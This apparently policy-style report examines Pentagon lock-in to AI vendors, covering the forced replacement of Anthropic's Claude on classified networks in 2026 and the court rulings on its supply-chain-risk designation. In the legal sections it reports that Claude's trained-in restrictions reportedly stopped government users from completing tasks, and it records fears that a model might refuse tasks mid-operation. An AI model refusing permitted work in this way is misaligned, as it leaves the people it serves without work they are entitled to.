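The Pentagon has a longer record with fighter engine suppliers than with AI vendors, and it has paid for a second engine supplier before. By the late 1970s, Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of engines for the F-14 and F-15, and officials criticized the company over costs and its slow response to their concerns. The F-16 worried them more because it had only one engine, so an engine failure could destroy the aircraft. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop a rival engine, the F110, and paid Pratt & Whitney to improve its own, the F100. Those efforts cost over $376 million and $600 million, respectively, according to Bolkcom (2006), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*.

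In 1984 the Air Force split its fighter engine order between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force went ahead because it wanted protection against production stoppages, more responsive contractors and lower prices in later rounds. General Electric won three-quarters of the engines in the first year, but Pratt & Whitney had the larger share again by the fourth year.

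In *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO testimony to Congress, Sullivan (2007) reported that in the first four years engines cost nearly 30 percent less to buy than the program had forecast. Support costs were about 16 percent lower, and costs over the engines' whole life were about 21 percent lower. Bolkcom gives the whole-life savings as $4 billion of an $18.8 billion program over 20 years.

The 21 percent figure is uncertain. The savings figures came from the Air Force, which had chosen the competition, and they rest on a forecast of what a single supplier would have charged. In 2006 Pratt & Whitney wrote that there was "no evidence" the competition had saved money, and a Pentagon briefing described the benefit as minimal. But both were then arguing against a second engine for the F-35, the company to keep its monopoly and the Pentagon to save $1.8 billion.

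The change in contract terms is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Before the first award, the Air Force made both companies quote six years of prices for engines, spare engines, support equipment and technical data, and it held them to those prices. Bolkcom writes that the government had previously obtained fixed prices only after an engine had been in service for several years.

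The dispute over a second engine for the F-35 shows how hard it is to prove in advance that a second supplier will pay for itself. GAO estimated that the F136, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, would add between $3.6 billion and $4.5 billion to a $53.4 billion program. Competition would have to cut costs by 10.3 to 12.3 percent to recover that, and Sullivan thought it could. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, put the necessary savings at about 18 percent, and that the Pentagon's own cost analysts expected no net savings.

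Much of the gap came from what each side counted. The Pentagon's 2006 analysis spread the development cost over 3,036 engines, but Bolkcom thought the number, including spares over the aircraft's life, could be more than twice that. The analysis also left out competition for maintenance, although support makes up 72 percent of a typical program's cost.

Two Pentagon advisory groups, in 1998 and 2002, rated the cost savings from a second engine as marginal but saw clear benefits for readiness and for the responsiveness of the companies. Opponents said that an engine fault had never grounded a whole fighter fleet. Bolkcom answered that the Marine Corps grounded 106 Harrier jets in 2000 after investigators blamed a faulty engine bearing for a crash.

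Congress stopped funding the F-35's alternate engine in 2011, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce ended development that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012). Many officials suspected that short-term budgets had mattered more than long-term benefits, Rodriguez writes in *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. Funding for a second supplier is always vulnerable to this, because the government pays now for a benefit that may come in ten years or not at all.

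Even two engines would not have made the F-35 fully independent of either company. Pratt & Whitney was responsible for parts common to every aircraft, such as the exhaust nozzles and the lift fan, whichever company made the engine core. The Navy had tried a weaker kind of competition in the 1980s, paying Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's F404 engine to General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that the arrangement improved responsiveness somewhat but was not an ideal competition, because the two companies weren't competing on design. Running one developer's AI model on two clouds has the same limit, because the cloud providers don't compete on the model's design.

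A second AI supplier should be cheaper than a second engine maker. AI developers sell to the public and pay for most of their own development, and splitting the orders doesn't slow the learning that makes a factory efficient. The Pentagon's extra cost is mostly in reviews, testing and integration. The Air Force got its savings on engines by holding a contest every year and shifting orders between the companies. Approving several AI vendors makes such a contest possible, but the Pentagon hasn't said whether it will make them bid against each other for each year's work.

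### Open interfaces

An interface is the agreed format in which two pieces of software exchange information. If Palantir documents how Maven sends a question and its attached files to a model, any developer can build a connection without Palantir's help. The Pentagon calls this a modular open systems approach, which its intellectual property office describes as both a business and a technical strategy (DoD's *Intellectual Property Cadre*). The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, advises program managers to obtain interface definitions, even for proprietary parts, and to plan for handing the work to another contractor or to the government (DAU's *Software Acquisition*). Hegseth ordered a stronger version of this in his January 2026 memo.

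Open interfaces mainly reduce rework. In the logistics command's hypothetical budget, halving the cost of rework would lower the price of a new platform from $6 million to $4.5 million. Retesting would cost the same as before, because two models can give different answers to the same question in the same format.

Separate approval by each military department adds to the remaining cost. Courtney points out that if the Air Force had certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines, certification would have to start over before the Navy could use it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers are not required to read the Air Force's results. He proposes an "AI bill of materials", a standard file that would travel with each model and list its origins, its security test results and the government's rights to each component. It would cut the cost of re-authorization and retesting, which an open interface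 does not reduce. The file's reliability would depend on the developer's answers, and the Department has not adopted the idea.

### Rights to the model and the data

A customer can replace a supplier more easily if it owns, or has a license to use, what the supplier made for it. For example, GAO reported in 2006 that the Army and Air Force lacked the rights to technical data on the C-17, the F-22 and other equipment, so they had to change their plans to do maintenance themselves or invite other companies to bid for spare parts. GAO advised settling such rights early, when the government has the most bargaining power.

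DoD published a new *Intellectual Property Guidebook* in April 2025 and added a supplement on AI in August (DoD, 2025). Trope reports that one goal listed in the supplement is to keep a system running "without contractor dependence or vendor lock". The supplement advises programs that expect to retrain a model, or move it between platforms, to plan how they will secure rights to the training data, weights and documentation.

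Trope mainly criticizes the supplement for leaving open whether the developer, the government or one of the developer's competitors would do the retraining. That choice determines who controls the model, because retraining can change what it will do. One passage links rights over the weights to the ability to "modify the model's behavior", and a developer that limits military use could read that as a plan to remove its limits. Trope expects some companies to decline to bid. He also notes that the Department may be unable to alter a model if it buys access as a service, which is roughly how it buys most of its frontier AI.

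The Department must also decide how broad a license to buy. According to an article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026), the standard government-purpose license covers every federal agency and its contractors, which is far more than one program needs and may cost too much. The Department is therefore exploring narrower, specially negotiated licenses. Courtney worries instead that commercial licenses can confine a model to one program, one group of users or one environment, so that another service has to buy it again. He wants every future AI contract to allow Department-wide use. Because a narrow license saves money on the first contract but adds to the switching cost of the next, no single rule will suit both.

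The Department is unlikely to get full rights to a leading company's model weights at a price it would pay, because the weights are most of what the company has to sell. But the logistics command could insist on owning its prompts, logs, test questions and staff's corrections, in a format that other companies' software can read. These matter little to a developer's business and would supply most of what the command needs to refine and test a replacement. Under other transaction agreements, the Department's negotiators have to ask for such rights. The 2025 agreements that The Intercept obtained are too heavily redacted to show whether they did.

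### Federal purchasing rules

Civilian agencies have firmer instructions. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to guard against lock-in when buying AI by using contract terms that cover moving data and models to another supplier, passing on knowledge when the contract ends, and clear pricing. The memorandum exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes every classified military network. The Department can copy the terms, and its own guidance has similar aims, but the memorandum doesn't require it to use them on classified networks, where losing a supplier would do the most harm.

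### Open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights the government holds, such as one of Reflection's. The Department could copy it to any approved cloud or appliance, retrain it, and keep using it if Reflection closed or decided to stop supplying it. In the calculation above, such a model would have a much smaller p, though it would share the same host if the Department put it there.

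The Department would still depend on someone to improve an open model. If the developer stops updating it, the model will fall behind, and the Department would need its own engineers to adapt it, or a contractor who then becomes hard to replace. The Department would also still need chips, most likely from NVIDIA. Courtney warns that many publicly available models have licenses that rule out commercial or government use, so someone has to read the license before the model goes into a military system.

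Open models are probably most useful as a reserve. If a leading company's model were unavailable, a somewhat worse open model would still be far better than none. The Department could keep one approved and tested on a host that its main model doesn't use. Having this reserve would also strengthen the Department's position in negotiations with other vendors.

Toh and Mullins want the government to go further and rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and would not replace commercial technology. It would help most with Maven, where one company owns the software that holds the data. It would be the slowest of these remedies, because the Department would have to compete for scarce engineers with the companies it depends on.

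### When the supplier is also foreign

An ally that buys from a foreign supplier also depends on the supplier's government. Britain was the largest foreign partner in the F-35 and committed $2 billion to its development phase, about 8 percent of the cost. Rolls-Royce had a 40 percent share of the second engine. In 2006 Britain's top procurement official reportedly said his country would leave the program if Washington cancelled that engine and did not settle a dispute over sharing the aircraft's technology. Britain signed up for the next phase that December, after Washington gave it assurances about the technology. Congress later ended the second engine, and Britain stayed in the program and flies the F-35 with Pratt & Whitney's engine. Its money and its threat to leave helped it get access to the technology but gave it no say in how many engine suppliers there would be.

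European forces are in a similar position with AI. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so like the Pentagon it relies on Palantir. It also relies on Washington, which could restrict exports or support. In a dispute with a US company, the Pentagon can change its own rules, ask Congress for a new law or use its influence as a domestic customer. A European defense ministry has none of these options, and it had no part in the decision to exclude Anthropic.

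In the illustrative calculation, a 1 percent yearly chance that Washington would cut off an ally has the same effect as the shared integrator. With three American models on three American hosts, the ally would have a 1.0 percent chance of having no model, and a fourth American supplier would barely change that. Adding one European model on a European host, with the same 6.9 percent chance of failure as any other pair, would lower that chance to about 0.07 percent. The European model could be worth keeping even if it were noticeably worse than the American ones, as long as the ministry tested it and trained some staff to use it before a crisis.

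## Replacing Claude on classified systems

The Pentagon had no second model in place when it ordered Claude off its classified networks in March 2026, so it had to approve and install a replacement during a war with Iran. Officials say the replacement took about seven months. The switch is the best available test of how hard it is to change models, but the Pentagon has published almost no measurements from it. Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how difficult the change appears.

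### What depended on Claude

Claude was still the only frontier model on the classified networks in early March. The military used it mainly to find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarize them, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon adviser Lauren Kahn described Claude's role as closer to that of a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few controlled places and had no connection to weapons. That should have made it easier to remove than a model that carries out long tasks by itself.

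It was harder to replace what people had built around the model than the model itself. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write many of the prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) in Palantir's Maven system, according to Air Force Times (2026). One person familiar with the work expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. The military was using Maven in combat at the time. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that US forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI.

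In February, before the break, one official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies "are just behind" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). A day later, a senior official predicted that disentangling it would be an "enormous pain", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). These admissions are fairly good evidence that replacing Claude would be difficult, because the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic at the time and had reason to play the difficulty down.

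### The order and its moving deadline

The Pentagon set the removal date three times, each time later than before, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Order, 2026 | Issued by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Hegseth, in a public post | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer | 2 September |
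| 2 April | Davies, in a second memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its own contractors | 1 September |

Davies's March memo covered every Department system, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, though Claude was not necessarily running in all of them. Contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only if the mission was critical, there was no viable alternative, and there was a plan to limit the risk. The Department hasn't said whether she granted any.

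Her April memo was nearly identical, but it restarted the 180 days and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May, seven weeks later. When the research laboratory wrote to its contractors in July, they had less than eight weeks left to finish, although it had told some of them earlier.

Many contractors first had to find out whether they used Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so a program may send text to Claude without its users knowing. The laboratory's contractors reported what they found through an online form. If other parts of the Department also relied on such reports, its count of remaining uses left out any that contractors failed to find. Some companies moved much faster. Capital Brief reported in the first days after the ban that ten defense start-ups backed by one investor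 were already replacing Claude, and that Lockheed Martin would probably follow. A start-up that uses a model to write code on an ordinary office network has far less to re-approve than a military command that uses one on a secret network.

### Resistance in March

Two weeks after Davies's first memo, some military users were slow to stop using Claude, and others were preparing to go back to it if the dispute ended. One official told Air Force Times that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change was wasteful. Some people were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a task they had given to Claude. Developers who had built agents to sift data expected to lose them. Contractors were deciding whether to commit to a rival or to remove Claude in a way they could quickly reverse.

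These complaints mix concerns about model quality with concerns about lock-in. An IT contractor said that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which is a complaint about quality. The developers who would lose their agents were locked in, because they would have had to rebuild them even for a better model. It is unclear from the interviews how much of the resistance came from each problem. The interviews also date from the first weeks, when users had little experience with the alternatives.

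### When Maven changed models

No exact date is public for Maven's change of model, but if the following three accounts are accurate, it finished between about 11 and 18 weeks after Davies's first order. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In late May, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven. On 10 September Emil Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which suggests the move was complete by early July.

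That was much faster than some predictions. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, had told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. However, only the model inside Maven changed, which under the Department's guidance normally requires a security review but not a new authorization to operate (ATO). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The weeks were probably spent on the review, rewriting prompts and workflows, and choosing a time when analysts could tolerate the disruption. Neither Palantir nor the Department has published how long the review of ChatGPT or Grok took, which would be the most informative figure on accreditation.

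### What "90 percent" counts

Michael's estimate that 90 percent of the work had moved is the only figure for the whole transition, and it is hard to interpret. In an interview reported in late August, he said that "over 90%" of Anthropic's software was gone, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. Two weeks later he told reporters that "about 90%" had transitioned. Either progress had stopped or he was describing different things. His August remark concerned all the Department's systems, while Vincent reported his September remark in a story about classified systems. He did not say whether he was counting users, programs or contracts. If he was counting programs, a rarely used tool would count as much as Maven.

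The last tenth could well have been the hardest. Commands tend to save for last the systems they understand least or can't risk interrupting, and Davies's exemption was designed for that kind of system.

### Whether the move was finished

Michael had promised to finish by the end of September, and the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. In mid-October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told a television interviewer that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Belfiore (2026) pointed out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. Palantir knows better than anyone outside the Department which models Maven uses, so his statement is good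 evidence that Claude was replaced. It is weaker evidence that operations were unaffected, because Palantir gains if customers believe it can swap models without disruption.

On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the Pentagon might still not have found an adequate replacement for Claude and was struggling to remove it from critical systems. The two articles they cite for the struggle date from March, before most of the work had happened. Their doubt about the quality of the replacement is more reasonable, because nobody has published the evidence that would settle the question.

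Claude's removal from classified systems was therefore probably complete or nearly complete by mid-October. The Department has published no final count, and some use under an exemption could continue without outsiders knowing.

Claude's return looked unlikely. Michael said in May that talks with Anthropic were paused because of its lawsuit, even though other parts of the government were using its models. He confirmed the ban again in early September, after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested a softer position (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Reuters reported that an appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, four days before the deadline. The ruling gave anyone hoping for a reprieve less reason to wait. By early December, there was no public sign of new talks.

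### How good the new models are

Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, but he gave no numbers. The Department was unlikely to keep installing new versions of a product it was removing, so users may have compared a recent ChatGPT with an aging Claude. If so, their preference would show the benefit of updating a model as much as the benefit of changing supplier. Grok's speed also does not resolve the complaint about its consistency, because a quick answer is of little use to an analyst checking a target if it changes when the question is repeated.

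In early March the Pentagon began a comparison, asking 25 "power users" from five regional commands, people who already relied heavily on AI, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told The Star that users had resisted the alternatives less than expected, although some had thought they would prefer Claude. This carries some weight, since heavy users had the most to lose from a change. The official declined to share scores or rankings, and said only that the Department might consider publishing the final evaluation.

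Even the full results might not settle much. If users had no real preference between two models, 17 or more of the 25 would still favor the same one about one time in ten by chance. If the Department split the users evenly, each command would have only five, too few to show whether a model suits one region's work better than another's. The test also measured which models users favored, and people can favor a model that makes more mistakes if it writes well.

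The official did say that the models answered the same prompts differently, and that users got the best results by tailoring their requests to each one. Prompts written for Claude would therefore have needed rewriting, which fits the warnings about Maven's workflows.

Scientific American reported that Kahn worried users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes after the changeover while the new model made different ones. Sankar's assurance about operations doesn't address this, because staff may not notice such errors at the time. To test Kahn's concern, the Department would need error rates for the same tasks before and after the change, and it has not published any.

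### Costs and lost functions

The Department has not said what the replacement cost. Saunders said the cost was substantial and that the change also meant lost productivity. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. It isn't public whether the company charged the government for rebuilding its software or paid for the work itself.

Much of the cost of replacing Claude may be staff time that never appears in a budget. If 1,000 analysts each lost two hours a week for 20 weeks while they rewrote prompts or went back to spreadsheets, the total would be 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

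No public list of the lost functions exists. Users described searches they had to do by hand and agents they expected to lose, but nobody has reported whether the new models restored them. Some may have come back in a better form, and others may have disappeared because the person who built them had moved to another post.

### What the replacement shows about lock-in

The argument that lock-in was modest rests on speed. The Pentagon changed the model in its main AI system within about four months, during a war, while some authorizations alone take longer than that. The final deadline for the whole Department was only 33 days later than the one Hegseth first announced. If Anthropic had locked the Department in tightly, the resistance in March should have led to a series of public extensions after September, and it didn't.

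But an ordinary command would not be under the same pressure to switch. The president and the defense secretary had both ordered the change, staff feared for their careers, and exemptions needed the signature of one senior official. A logistics command that wanted to change models because a rival was 10 percent better would have to wait its turn for a security review and pay for the work from its own budget. It could also decide that the change wasn't worth the trouble, which the Pentagon's users could not. A mandatory switch shows how long switching takes, but not whether a command with a choice would switch.

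The war could have slowed or sped up the replacement. Analysts in the middle of a campaign have little time to learn a new tool, but urgent operations can also move an approval to the front of the queue.

Anthropic's cooperation also made the test easier. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Amodei said he wanted to avoid leaving troops without important tools during major combat. The copy of Claude on the classified network kept working while the Department prepared its successor, so Maven's users were never without a model. If a serious security flaw, for example, had made Claude unavailable on the day of the order, the same schedule would have left them without a model for 11 to 18 weeks. A second model already approved and tested in Maven could have closed most of that gap.

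Replacing Claude also tested only the model layer, which is the easiest to replace. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Palantir's Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Department was becoming more dependent on Palantir while it ended its dependence on Anthropic.

The half-year therefore shows only that the Pentagon can change the model inside a platform in a few months, at an unknown cost, when it has strong backing and a cooperative outgoing supplier. Now that Maven has both ChatGPT and Grok, the Department could get better evidence about ordinary switching than the removal of Claude provided, by recording how often commands move work between the two without an order and how many hours each move takes.

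## The legal power to exclude an AI supplier

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude without a special law by letting the contract lapse and choosing a competitor, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help with the change. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth went further and declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk under two federal laws, which let the Department keep a supplier out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Two courts have since reviewed the declaration, one for each law, and they disagree.

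### The laws of 2010 and 2018

Congress passed the older law, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack the Pentagon through the global computer industry, for example by hiding malicious code in a component. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it to spy on it or degrade it. The law applies only to national security systems, such as classified military networks, and to equipment that goes into them.

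Before using Section 3252, the defense secretary must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell committees of Congress which milder measures the Department considered and why they would not work. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Nobody has to warn the supplier first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress did not require a warning because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing.

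Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because the head of any federal agency can use it and it covers information technology in general. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes its definition of supply chain risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The definition covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. If the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can delay notice until it has dealt with the emergency.

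| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense secretary | Head of any federal agency |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology in general |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the law | Before the decision, or afterwards in an urgent case |
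| Report to Congress | Required | Required |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

As the last row shows, challenges under Section 4713 must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can hear them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, a petition in the D.C. Circuit over Section 4713 and a lawsuit in California over Section 3252.

Neither law gives the Department power over a contractor's unrelated business. Hegseth nevertheless announced on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this.

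### From the deadline to the designation

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to replace Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, with a term allowing any lawful use. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the country's defense needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

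Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished the written justification, a four-page memo, on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an operational veto and that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

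In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of a July court hearing, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented. Anthropic was an American company that already had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on almost everything. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

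Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons the risk had grown. The Department had also worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without recording any supply chain concern.

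The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin thought the contract talks were evidence against this. They had stayed polite and continued after the designation, which suggests that the refusal alone had not made the company an enemy. The emails are good evidence on this point because they record what Michael thought at the time, before any court had asked him to explain himself.

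Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Due process entitles a company to be heard when officials damage its reputation and also take away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. An earlier exchange might have changed the outcome, because the main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. The company had no such access and could have quickly explained this.

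The designation also failed under Section 3252 itself. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The record contained no discussion of a milder measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations called for it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. The justification also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude around a military operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates.

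Lin's ruling left the Department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

### The ruling in Washington

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

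Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In their view, Section 4713 concerns a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives, so a company that builds limits into its product can pose a supply chain risk even if it means no harm. They found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

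Lin had considered similar facts and drawn the opposite conclusion. The refusals she discussed involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix them. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use, and Amodei then confirmed to the Department that the company had no objection. These explanations help Anthropic much less if motive is irrelevant, because a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation is equally useless whether its developer was malicious, careless or principled.

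The courts also differed on how much a company's values affect its model. Lin treated the two prohibitions as contract terms that could not affect a copy of Claude already in use. The majority described how Anthropic trains Claude on principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model with that training might refuse a surveillance task even without a specific rule against it. Lin answered that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model on realistic prompts before installing it. Such tests should catch a model that refuses often, though they could miss refusals triggered only by unusual requests. But the concern about refusals, like the one about harmful updates, applies to every leading developer.

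On due process, the majority held that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Judging by the docket, that chance seems to have come slowly. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Department's decision on reconsideration. By then the Department was well into replacing Claude.

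The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the order, which gave commands six months to remove the product. The government can reasonably reply that removing Claude overnight during the war with Iran could have done more harm than leaving it in place for a while. That explains the slow removal, but not why the Department couldn't have spent a week hearing Anthropic's side first.

The free speech claim failed because the majority thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority may have disagreed with Lin partly because the two courts reviewed different sets of actions. She reviewed three, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott, both of which went far beyond managing a contract. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion, which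 is much easier to explain as a response to a failed negotiation. But the justification for that exclusion came largely from the same Michael memo, according to Bot Mutiny, so the two courts did reach different conclusions about the motive behind one document.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Section 4713 was aimed at covert, hostile acts, and that a supplier openly insisting on its terms had not committed any. Axios reported a similar remark from the bench at the May hearing: "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness". Party loyalty doesn't explain the split, since Republican presidents appointed all three judges. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

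Much depends on the words "otherwise manipulate". In the majority's favor, Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, so manipulation may not require malice. In Henderson's favor, lawyers normally read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which here are sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Refusing to sign a contract doesn't resemble any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions of the law described different threats.

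The change from "adversary" in 2010 to "any person" in 2018 helps the government a little, because under the newer law it doesn't have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. But Congress may have wanted the wider phrase to cover an American engineer who plants malicious code, and that wouldn't show whether it also meant to cover a company that announces its limits in advance.

### The request for rehearing

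On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to hear the case again. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. It also said the decision conflicts with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

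A recent D.C. Circuit ruling looks especially useful to Anthropic. On 18 August the court held that the Pentagon had to give Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, advance notice and the unclassified evidence before labeling it a "Chinese military company", unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on that case nine days later. It would be odd for a Chinese company to have a stronger right to a hearing than an American one. The government can answer that Section 4713 expressly allows late notice in an emergency, so the full court may have to decide how much proof of an emergency to require.

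No decision on the request had become public by early December. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines, which would be the better guide to Anthropic's chances.

### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
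|---|---|
| Exclusion under Section 4713 | In force |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Blocked by the California court |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Agencies may not carry it out, under the same ruling |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic | Blocked by the same ruling |

The Department can therefore keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. A defense contractor can still use Claude in work for other customers, and a civilian agency can buy it. Anthropic's victory in California, under the law that covers only national security systems, does not return Claude to classified networks because Anthropic lost under another law that covers both those systems and the rest of the Department's information technology.

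Either ruling could change. The request for rehearing doesn't suspend the exclusion, which would continue even if the full court took the case, unless the judges also ordered a pause. In California, Lin decided to cancel the designation and issue a permanent injunction, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

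### The government's argument

The D.C. Circuit received 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer's brief argued that accountable officials must decide how the country fights. According to his summary after Lin's ruling, it also argued that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

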